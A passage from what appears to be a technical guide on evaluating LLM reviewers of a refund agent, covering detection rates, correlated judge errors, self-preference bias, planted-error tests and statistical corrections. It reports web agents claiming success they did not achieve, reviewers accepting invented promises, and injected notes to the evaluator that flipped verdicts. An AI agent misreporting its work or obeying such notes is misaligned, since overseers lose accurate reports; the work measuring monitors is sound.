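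A separate test measured false alarms on 100 samples from real sessions, half of which contained a decision that the user should have heard about. With plain logs, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm on 90% of the samples with such a decision and 88% of those without one, so its Youden's J was 0.02, barely better than guessing. Organised evidence raised Luna's J only to 0.10, but it raised GLM-5.3's from 0.10 to 0.38.

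Sun and colleagues also traced the failures that remained with their method. The model had all the evidence in view in every failure on real sessions, and in roughly 70% to 80% of failures on the code tasks. Better retrieval would help with the other code-task failures, but most of the errors were in judgement, so a reviewer can see both delivery dates and still approve the refusal.

### Panels and shared errors

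Adding reviewers reduces missed errors only if they miss different cases. Suppose three models each miss 30% of bad decisions independently, and the shop follows the majority. All three miss a given bad decision with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, and exactly two miss it with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9%. The majority therefore misses 21.6% of bad decisions. For the refund shop, that is 173 a week, compared with 240 for one model. If all three models miss the same cases, the majority still misses 30%, and the shop pays three times as much for the reviews.

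Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

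effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For these three models, the effective number is 1.4. Suppose a similar correlation in the refund panel means that its three reviewers give one shared answer on 56% of bad decisions and judge the rest independently. The majority then misses 0.56 × 30% + 0.44 × 21.6%, or 26.3%, of bad decisions. Other patterns of overlap would give different figures, and Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

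Agreement among many judges can be misleading too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single model matched or beat the panel on all three datasets in the study.

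Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent but less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models on their own. The refund shop would do better to compare a panel with its best single reviewer on human-labelled cases before paying for three reviewers.

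### Reviewers that favour their own kind

Models also tend to favour text from their own family. This is hard to measure because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answers. In a ranking of eight, models put their own answers 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges put them. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

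These judges didn't know which model had written each answer. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, and removing the scoring criteria left it almost unchanged. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so the study can't show whose rankings were more accurate. Awuni and colleagues found the same tendency between different models of one family, which gave each other 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than outside judges did. Much of this extra support correlated with how predictable the judge found the text, which suggests that familiar style plays a part.

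In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. In blind review, the judges no longer preferred their own selections. The preference returned when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true. This conflicts with Ansari and colleagues' result on names, but leaving the agent's model name out of the review has no downside.

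A reviewer that works from tool results should see less of the agent's writing style than one that reads the agent's explanations, though these experiments involved grading text and selections, not refunds. Using a reviewer from a different model family than the agent is a sensible precaution. If the shop switches its agent to the reviewer's family, the flag rate may fall even if the decisions haven't improved.

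### A supervisor with the same blind spots

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one agent supervising another built on the same model. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices and had been giving customers too many discounts and free items. For the project's second phase, Anthropic added a "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Cash approved or denied requests in advance, so its role was closer to blocking actions live than to reviewing decisions afterward.

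Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue. Someone who tracked only discounts would have seen a great success and missed these increases.

Anthropic doesn't report how many requests deserved approval, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that Cash was too lenient. Anthropic thinks Cash wasn't much help as a supervisor and may have been a hindrance. It attributes the two agents' shared blind spots to their running on the same model, though it didn't try a supervisor built on a different one. In one case, an employee proposed fixing the price in advance for a large delivery of onions in January. Neither agent objected, and the deal stopped only when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law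 bans such contracts.

Following set procedures helped more. Anthropic required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a product request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

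## How many bad decisions reviewer models catch

The example assumes that the refund reviewer catches 70% of bad decisions. A real team has to measure that share, and published tests suggest that it varies widely with the kind of error and how much of the record the reviewer reads.

### Why agreement with people is a poor test

Most tests of a reviewer model report how often its verdicts match human ones. When bad decisions are rare, a reviewer that passes everything also scores high. At the refund shop, it would match 92% of human verdicts, compared with 93% for the shop's actual reviewer.

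Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would match if each flagged cases at random at its own usual rate. The refund reviewer flags 10.2% of decisions, and a perfect human labeller would flag 8%. By chance, both would flag 0.8% of cases and both would pass 82.6%, so chance agreement is 83.4%. Kappa is (0.930 − 0.834) / (1 − 0.834), or 0.58. The reviewer that passes everything has a chance agreement of 92% and a kappa of zero. *Veritas* (2026), which uses kappa to compare automatic checkers of agents' work, makes the same point about a checker that always returns the majority label.

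Kappa can identify a reviewer that never flags anything, but it doesn't show what share of bad decisions a reviewer misses. Suppose a reviewer that is more cautious about flagging catches 45% of bad decisions and wrongly flags only 0.5% of sound ones. Its kappa is 0.57, almost the same as before, but it misses 440 bad decisions a week instead of 240.

Kappa also changes with the agent's error rate. If the agent improved from 8% bad decisions to 2%, the original reviewer's kappa would drop to 0.32, even though the reviewer would still catch 70% of bad decisions and pass 95% of sound ones. Anyone tracking quality over time should therefore record sensitivity and specificity separately.

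### A deployed reviewer that surfaced none of 23 defects

*Catching One in Five* is a study by the company Lumivate of its own food-ordering agent, which serves a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. Software generated test conversations with five to nine customer messages each. A reviewer model scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate operational result recorded whether the conversation had passed.

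An analyst then read the full conversations, including the tool calls, and listed a pattern only if the same fault recurred. The analyst found nine patterns in the first batch, and the automatic system had caught two of them (22%). Because there were so few patterns, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, but none of the conversations had a failing operational result.

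The study attributes both figures to the operational result, but the first batch's conversations were among those 100. The two captured patterns must have been found some other way, probably through an automatic log of low scores. The "one in five" in the title is a running estimate of about 18%, which is only rough because different things were counted in different batches.

### Noticing a fault and reporting it

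The reviewer model wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations, but none of those notes led to a failed operational result. The software based that result only on crashes, missing replies and some hard-coded checks, not on the reviewer's scores or notes.

The scoring form also lost information. Of the 125 notes, 114 described faults in confirming an order or keeping track of the cart. The form had no category for either, and 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. Someone reading the scores would have concluded that the agent had a problem with its tone.

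The flag rate of zero therefore mostly reflects how the reviewer's output was counted, and it doesn't measure how well the model reads. The refund shop could make the same mistake if its dashboard counted only a "policy violation" field while the reviewer put its doubts in a comment box. A later correction for missed errors can't fix a flag rate of zero.

However, the 125 notes don't show that the model was a good reviewer, because the study didn't check each one against human labels. Two annotators who separately read 80 conversations found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them, while the model wrote notes on 57% of its conversations. Unless those 80 had unusually few defects, many of the notes were probably false alarms.

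Those two annotators agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, which is 90%, but their kappa was only 0.61. They both found the same eight defects, and most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. The human count of 23 is therefore probably too low, since it came from a single analyst. The generator also favoured difficult conversations, such as cancellations and complicated diets, so the system might do better on ordinary orders.

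### Faults that show only across turns

A reviewer can't detect some faults from a single message. In one test conversation, the customer asks what a flat white costs in total, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then writes "ok cool, just confirm my order". To judge whether the agent confirmed the right order, a reviewer has to compare the last exchange with an offer made three turns earlier. In another conversation, the customer mentions a dairy allergy but still asks the agent to confirm the order. Even a polite reply may be a mistake, depending on what was already in the cart.

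*Catching One in Five* rates detection as "medium" for faults that one message reveals, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, and as close to none for faults that the reviewer can find only by following the whole conversation. These ratings are judgements, not measured rates. The 114 notes about carts and confirmations suggest that the model did notice some faults of the second kind, so the missing categories may explain the poor detection as much as the difficulty of the task does.

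The study proposes giving the reviewer the state before and after each turn, including the cart, the open offer and any declared allergies, but didn't test this. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a running summary of each case. A line such as "third request for a photograph; the first two were clear" would make it much easier to spot a customer the agent keeps stalling.

### Planting errors in correct runs

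Reading every run in full takes a lot of time, and people miss things. A planted-error test starts from a run known to be correct, introduces one error, and checks whether the reviewer flags it. Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk for this purpose in *trajectory-judge*. A script handles each request correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy, checking eligibility, paying the refund or escalating, and replying. Software then changes one step and replays the run, so the tool results stay consistent with the change. The test set has 100 correct runs and 50 runs with each of six faults, or 400 in all.

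Four of the faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged. One reviewer, the 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, saw only the request and the reply, so it had no way to detect these faults. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the cases containing them, depending on the fault.

The reviewer's flags were unrelated to the faults; it tended to flag refunds in general. It flagged 23 of 34 correct runs that ended in a first-time refund, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated an expired claim, a non-refundable item or another customer's order. Faults that Mohammadi could plant only in refunds therefore got the highest scores.

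Paired discrimination accounts for a reviewer's tendency to flag correct runs too, by subtracting the flag rate on the correct runs from the flag rate on the faulty runs made from them. Suppose a team copies ten correct refund runs and deletes the eligibility check from each copy. A reviewer that reads only the replies flags seven copies, which looks like a sensitivity of 70%. But it also flags the seven matching originals, so its paired discrimination is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. Another reviewer flags seven copies and one original, so its paired discrimination is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

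This measure is Youden's J with the sound cases matched to the bad ones. Matching matters because a reviewer may flag some kinds of case more than others. Mohammadi's reply-only reviewer flagged 76% of wrong-amount refunds and 33% of all correct runs, so an unmatched comparison would have given it a J of 0.43 on a fault it couldn't detect.

The table compares that reviewer with the same model when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one:

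| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply only: flagged | Reply only: paired | Every step: flagged | Every step: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Fetched the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Paid without the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Paid the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
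| Stopped before finishing | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The step-checking reviewer flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but with a sample that small, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At the refund shop, that rate would mean about 330 wrongly flagged decisions a week.

The reviewer model's results depended on its instructions as well as the evidence it saw. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the four hidden faults was 0.69. It still caught every payment made without a check or for the wrong amount, but it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent fetched the order twice and never read the policy.

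Both versions missed invented promises. Mohammadi added one of four false sentences to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The step-checking reviewer caught a false promise of a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 attempts in total. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the reviewer mentioned the invented content in its written reasoning and accepted it.

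Sensitivity can be very misleading on its own. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 99% of the faults because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one.

These results come from two small models on one simulated desk, and planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi also let the 14B model handle 60 requests itself. A rule-based checker found 13 bad runs, all of which had stopped too early, and the step-checking reviewer flagged six of them. In the same series of tests, it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven natural failures it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the request.

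### Newer reviewers on web agents

Larger models have been tested on a harder task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reviewer models on 1,302 expert-labeled runs by agents doing tasks on websites. It scored the reviewers on how well they detected success, so precision here means the share of runs passed by the reviewer that had succeeded. No reviewer's precision exceeded 70%. The best reviewer, GPT-4o, passed 83% of the successful runs, but about 30% of the runs it passed were failures.

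Many of the reviewers' errors came from accepting the agent's own account. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter but reported success, and the reviewer repeated the claim. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the reviewer recorded a purchase.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as reviewers on 292 runs from the benchmark. Precision rose to between 77% and 89%, but these reviewers passed only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. The paper's percentages imply that 92 of the runs had succeeded, so the newer reviewers missed at most about 9% of the failures. If a similar share of runs succeeded in the 2025 test, GPT-4o missed about one failure in six.

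The newer models therefore catch more failures but also raise many more false alarms. A reviewer that passed only 65% of sound refunds would wrongly flag 3,220 decisions a week. The difference is partly due to where the cut-off is set. The models also gave each run a probability of success, and a randomly chosen successful run received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one 87% to 93% of the time. A less strict cut-off would pass more sound runs but also more failures.

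Some of the apparent false alarms may also be correct. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, disputed 8 of 30 "success" labels sampled from the benchmark. Their own reviewer writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run, and then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It passed 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with more than 30% for earlier designs, and agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. An expert needed 32 experiments over three weeks, checked against human labels, to improve the reviewer to this level from a first version whose kappa was near zero. A team that writes one prompt and doesn't refine it is unlikely to match these results.

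### Which kinds of error get through

Reviewers do best when a stated rule or an obvious repetition shows whether a decision was bad. A reviewer given the agent's steps and the procedure can easily find a missing eligibility check or a wrong amount. Subramanian's results for detecting agents stuck in a loop were similarly good, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%. F1 combines the share of real cases that the reviewer finds with the share of its flags that are right, and is high only if both shares are high.

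The same models scored only 27% to 34% on unwanted side effects, such as buying something the user never asked for. Lù and colleagues had found this weakness in GPT-4o mini, which was right about 7% of the time when it flagged a side effect. With a side effect, as with an invented promise, the agent can complete every required step correctly and still add something wrong. To catch the addition, the reviewer has to check whether anything in the record calls for each action and each sentence.

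For the refund agent, a reviewer that reads the full record will probably catch a payment over the limit or a refusal with no policy lookup. It is more likely to miss a false statement in an otherwise correct reply, an unrequested change to the customer's account, or a case that the agent drags out over a week. Separately checking every claim in the reply against the tool results might help catch false statements, though Mohammadi didn't test this.

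### Running a planted-error test

The refund shop can run a planted-error test on its own records. It takes 50 decisions that people have confirmed as sound, covering roughly the mix of requests the agent normally receives. For each kind of error it wants to test, it copies all 50 decisions and plants that error in each copy.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) gives a starting list of nine alterations for agent logs, including a wrong value sent to a tool, a swapped tool, an invented call, a missing step and an altered result. The list is useful, but KC reports results only for text, from one small model, which is little evidence of how well reviewers handle agent logs. The shop should add errors from its own history, such as counting the refund window from the dispatch date.

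Each copy should contain one error, and the rest of the record should be consistent with it. If the shop changes a payment from $60 to $80 but the reply still mentions $60, the reviewer may flag the mismatch without detecting that the payment was wrong. At least one set of copies should include a message in which the customer tells the reviewer to pass the case. When Subramanian put a note addressed to the evaluator in wrong answers, the note reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts by GPT-5.6, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but 77% of those by a small Qwen model.

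The originals and copies then go through the normal review in random order, with the same model and prompt as the live work. The shop keeps a hidden list of them so it can exclude them from the weekly flag rate. It also follows each verdict to the dashboard, a check that would have caught Lumivate's disconnected result on the first day.

Suppose the reviewer flags 40 of 50 copies with a date error and 3 of the 50 originals. Its paired discrimination, the share of copies flagged minus the share of originals flagged, is 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74. If it also flags 6 of 50 copies in which the agent keeps asking for photographs, its score for that error is 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06, so it barely distinguishes those copies from the originals. With 50 copies of each kind, a measured sensitivity near 70% has a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points, so small differences between two prompts could be due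 to chance.

A reviewer can flag a faulty run for the wrong reason, so someone should also read the reasons it gives. Mohammadi's step-checking reviewer gave the wrong type for 74 of the 257 faults it detected. Such errors hardly affect a count of bad decisions, but they would mislead a team that used the fault types to decide what to repair.

The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the reviewer and after major updates to the agent. A new version of the agent may make different mistakes or explain them more persuasively. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies how a fixed judge's errors depend on the version of the agent it judges.

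The reviewer's sensitivity on the shop's real work depends on the mix of errors, and the shop chose the mix in the planted-error test. In that test, the reviewer caught 46 of 100 date errors and repeated photograph requests. It would catch 73% if nine out of ten real bad decisions were date errors and the rest were repeated photograph requests. The shop needs its random sample of human-labelled decisions to find out the real mix.

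## Estimating the true error rate from imperfect verdicts

The refund reviewer flags 1,020 decisions a week, although the agent makes only 800 bad ones. A team that knows how often its reviewer flags good decisions and misses bad ones can calculate the true error rate from the number of flags. But the refund shop has to estimate those two rates from human labels, and it can use the same labels to estimate the error rate directly, without any reviewer model. For measuring the error rate, the reviewer's 10,000 verdicts are useful only if they make that direct estimate more precise.

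### From the flag rate to the error rate

The flag rate depends on the error rate, *e*, and on Youden's J:

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + J × e

Solving for *e* gives

e = (flag rate − (1 − specificity)) / J

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

For the refund shop, the formula gives the true error rate in both cases. In an ordinary week, it gives (10.2% − 5%) / 0.65 = 8%, and in the week when the agent got worse, it gives (12.8% − 5%) / 0.65 = 12%.

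The positive case here is a bad decision. Some papers count a correct answer as positive, so their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, which is specificity here. Converting their formulas means swapping sensitivity and specificity, which leaves J unchanged, and replacing accuracy with 1 minus the error rate.

### Where the correction breaks down

A reviewer that wrongly flags 5% of sound decisions should never have a flag rate much below 5%. If the flag rate fell to 4.6%, the formula would give an error rate of −0.6%. A slightly negative result may be due to chance, but a strongly negative one means the specificity figure is out of date. *Catching One in Five* points out that if a check flags nothing, as happened with the food-ordering agent, the corrected rate is zero or negative at any sensitivity, so only human review can reveal the true rate.

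A low J magnifies every mistake in the inputs, because the formula divides by it. Suppose the shop believes that specificity is 0.95 when it is really 0.94. With the refund reviewer's sensitivity of 0.70, the corrected error rate comes out at 9.4% instead of the true 8%. With a weak reviewer that catches only 15% of bad decisions, J is 0.10 and the same mistake gives 17.2%.

The correction also requires current figures for sensitivity and specificity. In the week when the reviewer became harsher, its specificity fell to 0.92 and the flag rate rose to 13.0%. A shop that still used the old specificity of 0.95 would calculate an error rate of 12.2%, though the agent's true rate was still 8%. An outdated sensitivity can hide a real decline in the agent's decisions. If a new version of the agent gets 12% of decisions wrong but explains itself so well that the reviewer catches only half of them,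 the flag rate is 10.4%. With the old sensitivity of 0.70, the shop would calculate an error rate of 8.3%, almost the same as the earlier 8%.

### Correcting with 200 labels

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen decisions from the week and find 18 bad ones. The reviewer flagged 13 of those 18 and 11 of the 182 sound ones. Based on the labels alone, the estimated error rate is 9.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0% to 13.0%.

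The same sample gives a sensitivity of 13/18, or 0.72, and a specificity of 171/182, or 0.94. With the flag rate of 10.2% from all 10,000 decisions, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 6.3%. Its confidence interval has to allow for chance in three numbers, namely the flag rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an interval built on this variance:

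variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − e)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + e² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here *f* is the flag rate, *n* is the number of verdicts, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of sound and bad decisions that people labelled. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary cases to each count before applying the formula, because the plain version is unreliable in small samples. For the refund sample, their interval runs from 0.4% to 11.7%. This is wider than the interval from the labels alone, so using the reviewer's verdicts on 10,000 records made the shop's estimate less precise.

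Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. If the shop knew the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) would be about 0.5 percentage points. When the shop estimates them from 200 labels, the standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with 1.9 points using the labels alone. More verdicts would barely reduce it, because the term containing *n* is already tiny.

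Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, as intended, while intervals around the raw score almost never did except at a few error rates. Lee and colleagues then tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the 95% intervals contained the true share of wins in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model.

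However, all seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined on Chatbot Arena were too inaccurate for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Reviewers need to be more accurate when bad decisions are rare. By Lee and colleagues' condition, a reviewer that is equally accurate on bad and sound decisions has to be right about 85% of the time when half of all decisions are bad, but about 94% when 8% are.

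### Showing that the error rate is below a limit

Sometimes the shop only needs to know whether its error rate is below a limit, for example if it has promised its payment company that fewer than 10% of refund decisions are bad. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this. The test assumes that the error rate is at or above the limit until the evidence shows otherwise.

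An agent exactly at the 10% limit would have a flag rate of 5% + 0.65 × 10%, or 11.5%. The pass mark is lower, to allow for chance in the flag rate and in the measured sensitivity and specificity. If the labelled sample contains 16 bad and 184 sound decisions, and the shop accepts a 5% risk of approving an agent at the limit, the pass mark is a flag rate of 8.4%. The refund agent's error rate of 8% is within the limit, but its flag rate of 10.2% fails the test. An agent would need an error rate of about 5.3% to have an even chance of passing. A test that used only the 200 labels would be less demanding, since an agent with an error rate of about 6.5% would have an even chance of passing.

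If the shop knew the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the pass mark would be 11.0% and the refund agent would pass. Feng and colleagues use the term "Oracle Gap" for what a test loses when the reviewer's accuracy has to be estimated. They tested their method on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers from a language model. It did better than human labels alone when the reviewer was good. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better still, but no method matched the test with exactly known rates.

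Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations lose accuracy when failures are rare or the labelled set is very small. A sample with only 16 bad decisions is therefore a weak basis for a promise to a third party. The 5% risk also applies to each test separately, so a team that repeats the test every week will eventually pass a bad agent by chance.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the verdicts to adjust the human estimate without calculating sensitivity or specificity. The error rate is the flag rate minus the amount by which the flag rate overstates it. The shop knows the flag rate for all 10,000 decisions, and it can measure the overstatement on the labelled ones:

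PPI estimate = flag rate in all decisions − (flag rate in the labelled sample − share of bad decisions in the labelled sample)

Rearranging the terms shows why this works:

PPI estimate = share of bad decisions in the labelled sample + (flag rate in all decisions − flag rate in the labelled sample)

In the example, the reviewer flagged 24 of the 200 labelled decisions, or 12%, compared with 10.2% of all decisions that week. The sample probably contains more bad decisions than a typical 200 by chance, so the human estimate of 9.0% should be lowered. PPI lowers it by the full 1.8-point difference, to 7.2%.

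That adjustment is too large, because not every extra flag in the sample is an extra bad decision. PPI++, a refinement of the method, multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

PPI++ estimate = share of bad decisions in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in all decisions − flag rate in the labelled sample)

The estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, because a random sample has the same expected flag rate as the whole week. The choice of λ affects only the precision. The best value is the share of flagged decisions that are bad minus the share of unflagged decisions that are bad. In the refund example, these shares are 55% and 2.7%, so λ is about 0.52, the adjustment is 0.9 points, and the estimate is 8.1%. The shop has to estimate λ from its labels, which adds a little error in small samples.

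The Rogan-Gladen correction also fits this pattern. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that when sensitivity and specificity come from the labelled sample, the correction is the same formula with λ equal to 1/J. The four methods therefore differ only in how far they move the human estimate:

| Method | λ | Estimate from this sample | Typical standard error |
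|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 9.0% | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.52 | 8.1% | 1.6 points |
| PPI | 1 | 7.2% | 1.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1/J, about 1.5 | 6.3% | 2.7 points |

Ordinary PPI adds almost no precision here, because its precision depends on how often the reviewer and the human labellers disagree. In 200 decisions they should disagree on about 14, and that count varies by chance almost as much as the count of 16 bad decisions.

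*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proved that PPI's confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently confirmed that the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. *PPI++* (2023) introduced the weight λ partly because PPI can be less precise than human labels alone when the predictions are poor. If the reviewer is useless, the tuned λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone.

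### How much the verdicts can add

A standard error of 1.6 points instead of 1.9 is equivalent to having about 300 labels instead of 200. The reviewer's 10,000 verdicts are therefore worth about 100 human labels for this purpose. The limit comes from the correlation between the verdict and the truth. If the reviewer reads far more decisions than people label, PPI++ reduces the variance of the human estimate by at most the square of that correlation:

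correlation² = e × (1 − e) × J² / (flag rate × (1 − flag rate))

For the refund reviewer, the verdicts can remove at most 0.0736 × 0.4225 / 0.0916, or about 34%, of the variance. Combined with the verdicts, 200 labels can therefore give at most the precision of 200 / (1 − 0.34), or about 303, labels alone. Having the reviewer read a million records a week would add the equivalent of three labels.

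More accurate verdicts would help more than additional ones. If the reviewer wrongly flagged only 1% of sound decisions instead of 5%, the squared correlation would rise to 0.57 and 200 labels would be worth about 460. Raising sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 instead would make them worth about 400. Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching most of the missed errors because sound decisions are so common. The verdicts help less if the agent improves. At an error rate of 2%, the squared correlation falls to 0.14, and the 200 labels are worth only about 230.

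The squared correlation also determines when the Rogan-Gladen correction is worth using. If the correction and the human estimate use the same number of labels, the condition that Lee and colleagues derive amounts to a squared correlation above one half, and the refund reviewer's is well below that.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ranking holds generally for yes-or-no verdicts. In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance achievable from verdicts and labels alone, and the Rogan-Gladen correction is never more precise than ordinary PPI. Lowering the variance further requires other information that helps predict which decisions are bad, which might include the size of the refund.

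They also compared the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models, treating a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals from the Rogan-Gladen correction were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, so they couldn't show which model people prefer. The PPI intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and the PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

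Even so, those judges seem to have added nothing. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near one half, the ordinary formula for human labels alone gives an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, which is probably too low to make up for the error added by tuning λ on so few labels. A team should therefore routinely calculate the interval from its labels alone and check that using the reviewer improves on it.

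### Reusing labels from earlier weeks

So far, the labels and the verdicts have come from the same week. Labelling takes time, and a shop might prefer to label 200 decisions once and then rely on the flag rate. Suppose it has perfect measurements from an ordinary week, with an error rate of 8% and a flag rate of 10.2%, and applies each method to two later weeks:

| Later week | True error rate | Flag rate | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
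|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent worse | 12% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| Reviewer harsher | 8% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 10.8% | 9.4% |

When the agent gets worse, only the Rogan-Gladen correction finds the new error rate, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. It requires the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, but the error rate can change. PPI assumes that the flag rate overstates the error rate by as much as it did in the labelled week, but the overstatement has fallen from 2.2 points to 0.8. PPI++ is further off because it gives the reviewer's verdicts a low weight. That weight is right for reducing sampling noise in a fresh sample, but here it makes the estimate reflect only part of a real change in the flag rate.

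When the reviewer gets harsher, all three methods report a decline that hasn't happened, and the Rogan-Gladen correction is the least accurate. The old labels don't show which of the two weeks the shop is looking at. Lee and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that evaluators use the same judge and prompt throughout. But the reviewer's error rates can still change if the agent's work and writing style change, or if the provider updates the reviewer model.

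With 200 fresh random labels each week, PPI++ is right on average in both cases. The old labels can still be useful if the reviewer is stable. After ten weeks, the shop has about 2,000 labels, including roughly 160 bad decisions. Pooling them to estimate sensitivity and specificity cuts the standard error of the Rogan-Gladen correction for a single week from 2.7 points to about 1.0, which is lower than the standard error of PPI++ with that week's labels. Pooling is accurate only while the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so the shop could calculate both estimates and investigate if they differ by more than chance would explain.

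### Comparing an agent before and after an upgrade

Reusing the old measurements of the reviewer after an upgrade, when nobody has labelled the new version's decisions yet, can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose the refund agent's error rate falls from 8% to 6%, but the new version's writing style leads the reviewer to wrongly flag 8% of sound decisions instead of 5%. The flag rate rises from 10.2% to 11.7%, and correcting it with the old sensitivity and specificity gives an error rate of 10.3%. The shop would conclude that the error rate rose by 2.3 points when it actually fell by 2. It would also be confident in that result if it considered only chance variation in the flags, because a rise of this size over 10,000 decisions is more than three standard errors.

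The size of the mistake follows from the formulas:

bias = [e × change in sensitivity − (1 − e) × change in specificity] / old J

Here *e* is the new version's true error rate. In the example, the bias is 0.94 × 0.03 / 0.65, or 4.3 percentage points. When errors are rare, specificity receives almost all the weight.

Fiedler found this kind of reversal in real data. He compared the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Gemma got 23.4% of the biology questions wrong and Qwen 28.2%, a difference of 4.8 points.

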